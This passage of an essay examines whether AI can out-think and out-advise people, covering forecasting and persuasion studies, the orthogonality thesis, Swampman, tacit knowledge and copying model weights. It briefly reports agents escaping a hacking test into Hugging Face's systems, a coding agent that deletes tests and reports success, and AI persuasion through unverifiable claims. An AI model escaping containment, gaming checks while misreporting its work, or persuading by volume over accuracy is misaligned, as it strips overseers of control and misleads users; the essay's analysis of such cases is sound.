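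Deutsch's supporters reply that monkeys cannot even ask what an electron is, whereas people can state and discuss the problem of consciousness. McGinn can answer that people may understand a question without being able to understand its answer. His opponents then ask how we could tell a problem people can never solve from one they haven't solved yet, and he has no good test. Long failure is weak evidence that a problem can never be solved, because people failed to explain heredity for thousands of years before they succeeded.

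The universality argument is plausible as a claim about what people might eventually understand, given unlimited time and good written notes. It has little bearing on which agent out-thinks another when time is limited. A mind that differed from ours only in speed and memory could still outperform us at every task with a deadline.

### Where more thought stops paying

Some tasks leave little to gain from thinking better. Weather is the standard example, because tiny errors in measuring today's air grow into large errors in the forecast. Suppose that an error doubles every two days. Then better measurement extends a useful forecast according to this formula:

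extra days = 2 × log₂(improvement in measurement)

Measuring ten times as precisely extends a weather forecast by 6.6 days, and measuring a million times as precisely extends it by only about 40. The gains are smaller still in the real atmosphere, where the smallest errors grow faster than these figures assume. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that, because errors accumulate in this way, extra intelligence has only limited benefit beyond a certain point. It suggests that similar considerations apply to predicting human societies.

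But a system can be predictable overall even when its details are not. *The Power of Intelligence* notes that people can often predict the statistics of a simple chaotic system even when they cannot say what it will do at a given moment. For example, we know that next July in Vienna will be warmer than January, though we don't know whether it will rain on a particular day. An intelligent agent can also make a prediction unnecessary. A farmer who builds a reservoir no longer needs to know when it will rain, and the veteran doesn't have to foresee how the sister will react to a lawyer's letter if he persuades the brother not to send one.

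The same limit has an exact form for forecasts of single events. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, her average score is:

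*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

A more intelligent forecaster can eliminate the error that comes from misjudging an event's probability, but cannot reduce the error due to chance. If a candidate really has a 70 per cent chance of winning, a forecaster who says 60 per cent has an average squared error of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster, who says 70 per cent, has one of 0.21, an improvement of only 0.01.

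How much room there is for better forecasting depends on what "really has a 70 per cent chance" means. An election that looks uncertain to a newspaper reader may look nearly settled to somebody with better polls and a better model of voters. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay in Astral Codex Ten, contrasts a sports game with the question of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. The game may be largely luck, but according to the essay, someone with a deep enough grasp of AI and economics might know almost everything relevant to the jobs question. That is probably too optimistic, since the answer also depends on future wars, laws and inventions. Still, the comparison suggests that the limit on one kind of forecast may not apply to others.

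### Forecasting against skilled people

Narayanan and Kapoor think that chess is unusual in leaving so much room above human performance, and that in many important tasks people are already close to the best possible. They therefore predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

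Early evidence on forecasting favoured people over language models. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test of 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a model cannot have read them in its training data. Expert forecasters did better than the best language model of the time.

The gap then narrowed quickly. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported an adjusted Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best model. It estimated from the trend that models would draw level in late 2026. In a summer 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth, with more than 80 per cent of the top human forecasters' score.

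A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, expects events to falsify both predictions, though it allows that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035. The 2025 results do not settle the forecasting prediction, because catching up with individual experts is less than "meaningfully outperforming" a team of them. Both sides would also expect models to approach human scores quickly. If people are already near the limit, models should draw level and then stop improving, so the test is whether they keep improving after they match people.

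### Persuading people by text

The evidence on persuasion is better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

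Some of the human persuaders came through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. There were also professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
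|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI average. Forty-three debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

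The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and pace. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. Under the new limits, it tied almost exactly with the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12, down from about 37, and across all the groups the number of such claims predicted persuasiveness very well.

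In Bostrom's terms, the AI's advantage looks more like speed than quality. At equal speed and length, it only matched some of the best debaters in the world. The tie may understate its ability, because the researchers had told it to persuade by supplying information, and a strategy that depends on many facts works less well in short messages. It might have won with a strategy designed for fifty-word messages.

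An agent can also out-persuade another without having the better case. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and that listeners mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A good persuader may be more like Sidgwick's swindler than like a wise adviser. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

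None of this strictly refutes the prediction about persuasion, because changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's interests. The fourth experiment came closer. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Giving a few pence to a good cause is still very different from giving away one's savings. But at least for text conversations between strangers, the results count heavily against the idea behind the prediction, that skilled people leave little room for improvement. Canvassers normally work face to face, where writing speed doesn't help.

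### Mathematics and open-ended research

Mathematics turned out to leave as much room to surpass human ability as chess did. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and those in its top level, Tier 4, can take specialists weeks. The best model solved about 5 per cent of the Tier 4 problems in July 2025. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. Probably no single mathematician could match that across so many fields, even with much more time. However, each problem has a definite answer, and somebody else had already decided it was worth solving.

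Kirgis and colleagues tested work without those advantages in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model gave a similar result. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an essay on the findings titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

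Two cases are too few to support such a general claim, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. But the contrast with FrontierMath is what one would expect if deciding what to investigate and judging when a result is convincing are separate skills from solving a stated problem. The veteran used similar skills when he asked about the mother's promise. It is much less clear that the gap will last, because a year before Astra's score, Tier 4 also looked like a task AI could not yet do.

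### The gap between intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think comparisons of intelligence matter less than people suppose. They think power, the ability to change one's environment, is what affects the world. Humans have had roughly the same brains for tens of thousands of years, but their tools and institutions have made them enormously more powerful.

Radiology shows how far ability and influence can diverge. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55 per cent more radiologists since then. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan observes that this does not seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at some identified task. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

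*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* draws the stronger conclusion that many limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system, in laws, access rights and the habits of organisations, so the system could not remove them by improving its own design. Kapoor similarly argues in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems gain power in the world only through choices that people and institutions make.

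The argument works well for limits that better thinking cannot remove, such as the time a hospital takes to gain approval for a new scanner. It works less well when the limit is other people's decisions or computer security. A system that persuades better than a canvasser can influence those decisions. Security can also be breached. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. One way to get past a limit is to out-think the people who set it. The Hugging Face case shows that such limits can fail, though not how often.

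In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July 2026, Narayanan defends the framework unless and until there is some discontinuity, such as runaway self-improvement by AI systems. He also hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. He told the online magazine Persuasion that AI deserves to be taken seriously, and that one of his main disagreements is with people who expect it to transform society within a year or two. He could be right about that timing even if AI out-thinks people at most tasks well before it transforms society.

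### Whether better reasoning brings better ends

Bostrom argued that an agent could out-think everyone else without coming to want better things. His orthogonality thesis, which he published in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is close to Aristotle's cleverness. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's best-known example is an extremely capable machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

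The word "almost" covers a few odd cases. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible. It does not imply that a clever machine is likely to have bad goals, since that depends on how people make it.

Better reasoning can change what an agent does without changing its goals. A swindler who thinks further ahead may see that honesty pays better in a small town, where news travels. If he moves to a new city every month, the same reasoning leads him to keep swindling.

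Moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, have a reply. It needs three premises:

1. There are facts about what is good and right.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, as it would discover facts about physics.
3. Anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong has some motive not to do it.

If all three are true, a superintelligent paperclip-maker would realize that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and would take that into account when deciding what to do. Some realists add that certain desires are irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and argued that he has no reason for the exception.

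Bostrom's defenders attack the premise about motives, and their argument is stronger. The swindler may know perfectly well that he is doing wrong. A realist can insist that he does not *fully* understand it, but then "full understanding" seems to include caring, and the realist has not shown that more skill at prediction and planning would make him care. Bostrom can even accept that Parfit's man is irrational, because Bostrom's thesis concerns only means-ends reasoning, not everything that philosophers have called reason.

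A more modest reply does not need moral facts. The philosopher Peter Singer has compared reasoning to an escalator. People may step onto it for their own purposes and then find that it has taken them further than they meant to go. Someone who defends her own interests in public has to give reasons that others could accept, and she may notice that the same reasons protect other people too. This is plausibly part of how human concern has widened. But it depends on creatures who start out caring about somebody and want to justify themselves, and Bostrom's paperclip-maker need not do either.

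In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) sides with Bostrom on wisdom. He argues against what he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, the view that wisdom comes with sufficient intelligence because looking far ahead and considering other people help a system achieve its goals. For Chang, intelligence means pursuing a given goal, while wisdom means asking whether anyone should pursue it at all. In one of his examples, a coding agent told to clean up a codebase deletes the tests and some inconvenient files, then reports success, although the software is now harder to repair.

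His appeal to orthogonality assumes what is in dispute. He argues that intelligence doesn't imply wisdom, because if it did, orthogonality would be false, and it isn't. But someone who holds the intelligence-completeness thesis would say that orthogonality is false. Defining intelligence as accepting a goal also settles part of the question in advance. And the coding agent may have misunderstood its instructions, because anyone who asks for tidy files wants working software. A more intelligent agent would have realised this without questioning the goal.

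Chang's evidence from experience is more useful, though incomplete. He points out that language models have become far more capable in three years but still flatter users, state falsehoods and take unsafe actions. If greater intelligence automatically brought wisdom, these faults should be disappearing. Chang does not report how often they occur in each generation of models, so his evidence does not show whether they are.

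Chang proposes installing wisdom separately. Before a system acts, a layer above it would have to state how far ahead it is counting consequences, whose interests it is counting, and which losses would be irreversible. These questions are sensible, but an agent also needs a standard by which to judge its goals. If that standard is a further goal, the agent is reasoning about means again, one level up, and somebody has to choose the further goal. Chang accepts this. He says that no AI system can compute the final moral truth of every case, and he would refer hard cases to people with legitimate authority to revise the system's values, so his design depends on those people being wise.

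## Whether wisdom can be copied or handed on

Chang's design needs wise people to decide the hard cases, and becoming wise usually takes decades. Whether it can happen faster depends on what experience contributes. Experience might be part of what wisdom is, as having served in a war is part of being a war veteran. Or it might only be the usual cause of wisdom, as sunlight is the usual cause of a tan, though a lamp can also produce one.

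### A duplicate made this morning

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The strike destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. This "Swampman" moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

Suppose a similar accident this morning produces an exact duplicate of the veteran and leaves the original unharmed. By noon the brother and sister have asked the duplicate about their dead mother's house, and it has asked the same questions as the veteran and given the same advice. It seems to remember once making a family quarrel worse, but it has existed for only five hours and took no part in that quarrel.

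On one view, the duplicate is wise. It has the veteran's habits of attention, his concern for the siblings and his sense of his own limits, so it would handle any future case as he would. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* describes the intuition behind this view in Davidson's original case, where the creature would see, plan and wonder how it had got from a seminar room to a swamp.

Anyone who accepts this verdict must accept that wisdom depends only on a person's present state, and that somebody could in principle acquire it in an instant. They must also accept that a wise person can be wrong about his whole life, since the duplicate believes it is 63 and has a sister. Grimm's theory requires wise people to know where they stand, so the duplicate would not yet count as wise. Sharon Ryan's requires only justified beliefs, and the duplicate's apparent memories may give it as much justification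 as the veteran has. In any case, somebody could tell the duplicate what had happened. The news would distress it, but its advice about other people's families would hardly change.

The other verdict is that the duplicate is not wise. Davidson went further and denied that his replica had any thoughts. In a passage Ruth Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*, he wrote that "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". Some properties depend on the past. An exact duplicate of a divorced man is not divorced, because he never married, and he cannot remember a father he never met. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle explained knowing as having learned something and not forgotten it, and by that standard the duplicate knows nothing.

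Teleosemantics, the theory that mental states get their content from a history of evolution and learning, supports a similar conclusion. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* explains that, on this theory, Swampman's mental states either have no content or do not exist, except perhaps for raw feelings. The paper also reports an informal survey in which philosophers sympathetic to the general approach said they had not adopted the theory mainly because they found this consequence wildly implausible.

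The strict historical view implies that the veteran's question about the mother's promise is good advice, while the same question from a physically identical duplicate is meaningless noise. A milder version accepts that the duplicate has thoughts but says that wisdom, like a medal, has to be earned. Yet after a year of advising families, the duplicate would have plenty of experience and could presumably count as wise, even if its advice were no better than on its first day. The experience would then have made it count as wise without adding anything that people consult the wise for.

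Experience therefore seems to cause good judgement rather than form part of it. The historical view is right about memory and credit, since the duplicate has never apologised to a sister and deserves no praise for it. Aristotle and Hursthouse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, describe how people become wise through experience, and someone who accepts either verdict can agree with that account.

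The duplicate's chance origin also matters. A stranger who knew only that lightning had made the duplicate would have no reason to trust it, because lightning does not tend to produce true beliefs about families. If a machine had instead scanned the veteran and built a copy, the copy would be reliable because he was, and if he had learned different lessons, it would have those. Its beliefs would come from real quarrels, although not its own, so even someone who thinks wisdom needs the right kind of history could accept it as wise.

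### What people may have to undergo

Nobody can scan and copy a person, so people pass on what they know by talking, writing and demonstrating. Several philosophers have argued that some knowledge cannot be passed on in these ways.

Frank Jackson's example, in *The Qualia Problem*, is Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white screen. She learns every physical fact about colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* sets out Jackson's reasoning roughly like this:

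1. If physicalism were true, meaning that everything is physical, Mary would know everything about human colour vision before leaving the room.
2. When she leaves, she learns something new, which is what it is like to see colours.
3. So physicalism is false.

Jackson later gave up the argument. In *Postscript on Qualia* he says that someone could in principle deduce the redness of our reds from enough physical information about our world. But only the second step bears on wisdom. If it is true, even a complete library would leave something out, and the newcomer could read every study of family carers without knowing what it is like to nurse a dying mother for six years.

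In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), David Lewis replied that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to remember, imagine and recognise it, not knowledge of a fact. Laurence Nemirow proposed a similar view. One of Lewis's examples, recounted in The New Atlantis, is of someone who can recognise a C-38 locomotive by sight but cannot write down its geometry. Lewis also remarks that music students have to practise because information is different from ability. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Lewis does not claim that Mary gains only abilities, though many readers think he does.

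If Lewis is right, experience is again a cause, though a very hard one to replace. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* gives the example of Jill, who could not call the taste of wasabi to mind before she first tasted it, barring what Lewis calls super-neurosurgery or magic. The veteran's duplicate is an exception of that sort. Because it has the veteran's brain, it can imagine the shame of having wronged a sister, although it never wronged anyone.

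*The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument* (Raymont, 1999) defends Jackson against Lewis's reply. One common objection to Lewis is that a person looking at a particular red knows what it is like to see it, but a minute later may be unable to imagine that exact shade or pick it out from its neighbours. This is a serious problem for Lewis's definition, but it matters less for wisdom, because an adviser uses what remains after an experience is over. Imagining also comes in degrees. A newcomer who once looked after a sick grandmother for a month can imagine part of what six years would involve, whereas Mary has never seen any colour.

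L. A. Paul extended the argument to major decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her main example is having a first child, which she thinks teaches people what it is like to be a parent, something they could not have learned otherwise, and can also change what they care about most. Someone who wants to choose rationally would normally estimate how good each outcome would be for her. According to Paul, a childless person cannot make that estimate for parenthood, and she also cannot tell whether her present or future preferences should count. Paul suggests she could instead ask whether she wants to find out what parenthood is like.

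Elizabeth Harman answers that people can learn from others that an experience is likely to be good for them, even if they cannot yet imagine it. A person can sensibly refuse to have a leg broken without knowing exactly how it would feel. Harman's reply is strong where people's reports mostly agree, but Paul's argument has more force where they differ widely or where the experience changes the standard by which people judge it. In those cases, even someone who has had the experience may not be a good adviser. A devoted father, for example, judges parenthood with preferences that parenthood gave him, and he has never lived the life he would have had without children.

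### What testimony leaves out

Some moral advice seems hard to pass on even when it involves no new kind of feeling. Suppose the veteran tells the brother that it would be wrong to force a sale now, and the brother believes him. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) examines several explanations of what might be wrong with trusting someone's word on such a matter. One is that people ought to use their own moral understanding to form moral judgements.

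Alison Hills thinks this understanding consists of the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. The brother could repeat the veteran's verdict without having any of these abilities, like someone who has only memorised a sage's opinions. If he then discovered that his mother had paid his sister a full salary all along, he would not know whether the verdict still applied.

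People don't have the same worry when he trusts a surveyor on the value of the house. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, by Kenneth Boyd, discusses Robert Hopkins's explanation, which is that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, but some further norm may make it illegitimate to rely on it. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) agrees with Hills that testimony provides at best knowledge and not understanding, but denies that this makes relying on it bad. That seems right, because if the brother ignored reliable advice he couldn't yet explain, he would act worse and understand no more.

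In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills's account cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much. For example, a woman whose teacher once humiliated her may be no better at explaining why humiliation is wrong than someone who has only read about it, but she is more likely to notice in time that a joke is about to humiliate a colleague. On Sliwa's account, this shows greater moral understanding. The account also makes understanding an ability to gain knowledge, so understanding and knowledge are less separate than Hills believes.

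The dispute affects whether wisdom can be handed on less than one might expect. The ability to explain and the ability to notice are both more than a stock of verdicts, so the veteran cannot pass on either in a single sentence. But he can explain why the promise matters, ask the brother what would follow if there had been no promise, and correct the answer. Boyd argues that people can acquire moral understanding through this kind of cooperative testimony, even while they defer to the speaker.

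### Skills that people cannot put into words

An adviser can explain only what he can put into words. Polanyi (1962) observes in *Tacit Knowing* that people know things they cannot tell, such as how they keep their balance on a bicycle. Recognising a face is similar. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and he recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking.

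Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that medical diagnosis works like this too. A textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside. To the objection that such knowledge must be communicable because people teach it, Polanyi replied that a teacher relies on the pupil to work out what the instructions mean in practice, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell him.

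The sociologist Harry Collins observed this gap in physics laboratories. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed attempts to copy the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. A physicist who had made the simpler type before could build another in a few days. But Collins found nobody who had succeeded using only written sources, though several had tried. The successful laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls or the arrival of someone who already knew how.

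Even visits often failed, partly because the experts didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives the length of a wire as an example. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to the top electrode. Anyone working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

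Experts could also insist on details that did not matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

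Some of the missing knowledge was simply secret. One scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth "but not the whole truth". The study is therefore weaker evidence for knowledge that nobody could write down than it first appears, and Collins came to agree. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he separates three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken for no deep reason, because people keep secrets or don't realise what a learner needs to hear. Much of the laser-builders' knowledge was of this kind.
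- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Science could in principle spell it out.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the sense of which moves are acceptable in a martial art. Collins sees no way at present to make it explicit.

The veteran probably has all three. "Ask what their mother promised" is easy to write down once somebody thinks of it. Keeping his voice calm while the brother shouts takes bodily practice. What counts as an insult in that family and town is collective knowledge, and it may change within a generation.

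A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so physicists trying to build one soon knew if they had missed something. People who try to learn wisdom lack this advantage, and a young adviser who has misunderstood a veteran may never find out. Knowledge can also take much longer to pass on when results are harder to produce and check. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western scientists succeeded only in 1999 in repeating Russian measurements of sapphire from about twenty years earlier, and attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

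### What people inherit

People nevertheless learn much of what they know from others, including knowledge that nobody involved could explain. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people had given them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo themselves, ate large amounts of it, and grew steadily weaker.

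Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha probably made it safe through their preparation, which included using plenty of water. The explorers skipped steps whose purpose they could not see, much as the physicists left the capacitor on the bench. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Henrich concludes that people survive in such places mainly through knowledge built up over generations rather than individual cleverness. The explorers were few, exhausted and in a hurry, so the case does not show what clever people could have discovered with more time. The Yandruwandha also had a lifetime of practice. But it is hard to see how one person could have worked out the recipe, because the harm builds up slowly and has many other possible causes.

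Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) compared the abilities that make such inheritance possible. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On physical problems, such as tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a tool, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68 per cent. On social problems, which included copying a demonstrated solution and following someone's gaze, the children averaged about 74 per cent and the apes averaged between 33 and 36 per cent.

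Herrmann and colleagues inferred that humans have evolved a special ability to learn from one another, and that general intelligence alone does not explain the difference. The primatologist Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that the human experimenters were the same species as the children, which gave the children an advantage on social tasks in particular. That advantage may explain part of the gap, but it does not explain why children, who go on to learn far more than any chimpanzee, did no better on the physical problems.

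Wisdom differs from survival skills, but people plausibly inherit much of it too, in proverbs, stories, manners and law. If so, wise individuals deserve less credit than they usually get. Keith Taber, reviewing Collins's book on tacit knowledge, reports Collins's view that individuals are parasites feeding on knowledge located in society. That goes too far for wisdom, because somebody still has to see which inherited advice fits the case. The veteran's rule about keeping lawyers out until spring may have come from his grandmother. A cousin who had heard the same rule might repeat it to a family whose right to make a claim expires in February. If the veteran would notice that deadline, he deserves credit for his judgement, though his grandmother's generation deserves the credit for the rule.

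Good judgement can also mean following a practice that nobody can justify. A Yandruwandha cook who skipped a step that seemed pointless to save time could have made her family ill. But traditions preserve harmful practices in the same way, so deferring to a practice makes sense mainly when it has had a chance to fail and people would have noticed the failure.

The duplicate inherited all of its lessons instead of learning them from experience. The veteran also inherited some of his, which narrows the difference between them.

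### Copying a software mind

Software can already be copied exactly. Training a language model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file of weights can duplicate it, and the copy will respond as the original would, apart from chance variation. The copy gets every skill in the weights, including the kind nobody can describe, which Polanyi's pupils had to learn by example. Unlike Swampman, the copy resembles the original because it was made from it, and its abilities trace back to real training.

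Copying a model reproduces its faults as accurately as its wisdom. If incomplete feedback has made a model overconfident, as it did the adviser who heard back from only some of his clients, every copy will be equally overconfident. If a thousand copies then recommend the same settlement, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one recommendation. Copying would also spread bad aims.

Ordinary use did not change GPT-5's weights, so if the sister had told it what her mother promised, a copy of the weights alone would not include that conversation. An engineer could also copy the record of it, along with any notes and tools. But much of the original's usefulness may depend on people who cannot be copied with it, such as a mediator who knows when to overrule it.

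Collins denies that machines have knowledge, because they do not share people's social and intentional life, so he would say that the original had none to copy. This is hard to reconcile with how many of a society's unwritten rules language models have learned from text. A weaker version of his point still holds, because customs keep changing. A copy starts with the original's understanding of them at a certain date and will fall behind unless it keeps learning.

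Exact copying also requires a system that can run the same file. A model with a different design has to learn from the original's answers, and may miss what those answers do not reveal. Similar models can pick up more than intended. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points.

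Even a perfect copy does not inherit every relationship. If the sister told one model a secret and it promised to keep it, a copy with the full record would know the secret even though she never chose to confide in the copy. She might reasonably want to know whether the copy considers itself bound by the promise, and who else has the record.

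## Whether experience limits how fast wisdom can grow

Copying could spread a wise mind quickly, but some mind would have to become wise first. It seems natural to expect a faster thinker to get there sooner. The argument from feedback denies this:

1. To become wise about a part of life, such as family quarrels, a mind needs feedback from it.
2. Feedback arrives at the pace of that part of life. It takes ten years to find out whether a settlement lasts ten years.
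3. Thinking faster does not make the feedback arrive sooner.
4. So there is a limit to how fast any mind can become wise.

The conclusion follows, but how strict the limit is depends on how much feedback a mind needs and how much of that feedback other people have already collected.

### Kelly and Amodei on slow experiments

The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a version of this argument about science in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. The title is his word for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines that an AI smarter than any person appears on 12 February 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age, because nobody has the necessary data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Faster computer models would not remove the delay, since researchers would still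 have to check them against cells that live at their usual speed.

Kelly accepts that such an AI would speed up science, so his argument rules out an instant transformation but not a fast one. He goes too far when he tells readers to relax because the transformation will always seem near and never arrive. A century of medical progress in ten years, for example, would be a transformation even though it was not instant.

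One of Kelly's examples also looks weaker now. He quotes as fantasy a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could. It had learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, so Kelly was right that the problem needed data, but much of the data already existed.

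Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sees the same obstacle as Kelly but thinks it is smaller. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks how much being smarter would help with a given task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. More intelligence does little for an AI that is waiting for cells to grow, much as hiring pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists the speed of the outside world as one thing that can limit intelligence, along with missing data, chaotic systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

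Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and he thinks many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes. But he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments fail and many depend on the results of earlier ones.

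Neither writer has abandoned his position. Kelly (2017) listed the belief that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions he thought had no evidence. In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that intelligence needs imagination, perseverance and experience, and suggests that people can supply them. This is weaker than his original argument about slow experiments, which gives no reason to think that only people can persevere. Amodei repeated his definition of a powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected. His forecast for biology is still untested because its 5 to 10 years start only once such an AI exists.

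### How long the waiting takes

The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a program gains when only part of it can run faster. The same rule, Amdahl's law, applies to a mind that thinks faster but has to wait as long as before. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a mediator spends 30 per cent of a case thinking and the rest waiting for valuations, for replies and for people to calm down. If she thought ten times as fast, she would finish cases only 1.37 times as fast. Even if her thinking took no time at all, a case that now takes ten weeks would take seven, which is 1.43 times as fast.

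By the same law, faster thought alone could speed up biology tenfold, as Amodei forecasts, only if waiting accounted for no more than a tenth of the time that progress now takes. Otherwise AI would also have to reduce the waiting, by running more experiments at once or needing fewer of them. Amodei expects AI to do both.

Another calculation concerns the number of cases. Chance can hide the difference between good and bad advice, so one or two outcomes may teach nothing. Suppose that selling the house immediately ends this kind of quarrel 50 per cent of the time and waiting a year ends it 55 per cent of the time. The usual formula for the number of families needed to compare two such options is:

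families per option = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The number 7.85 comes from two common standards, a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The answer is about 1,560 families for each option, or 3,120 altogether. A mediator who saw four families a week for fifty weeks a year would need almost 16 years to see them all.

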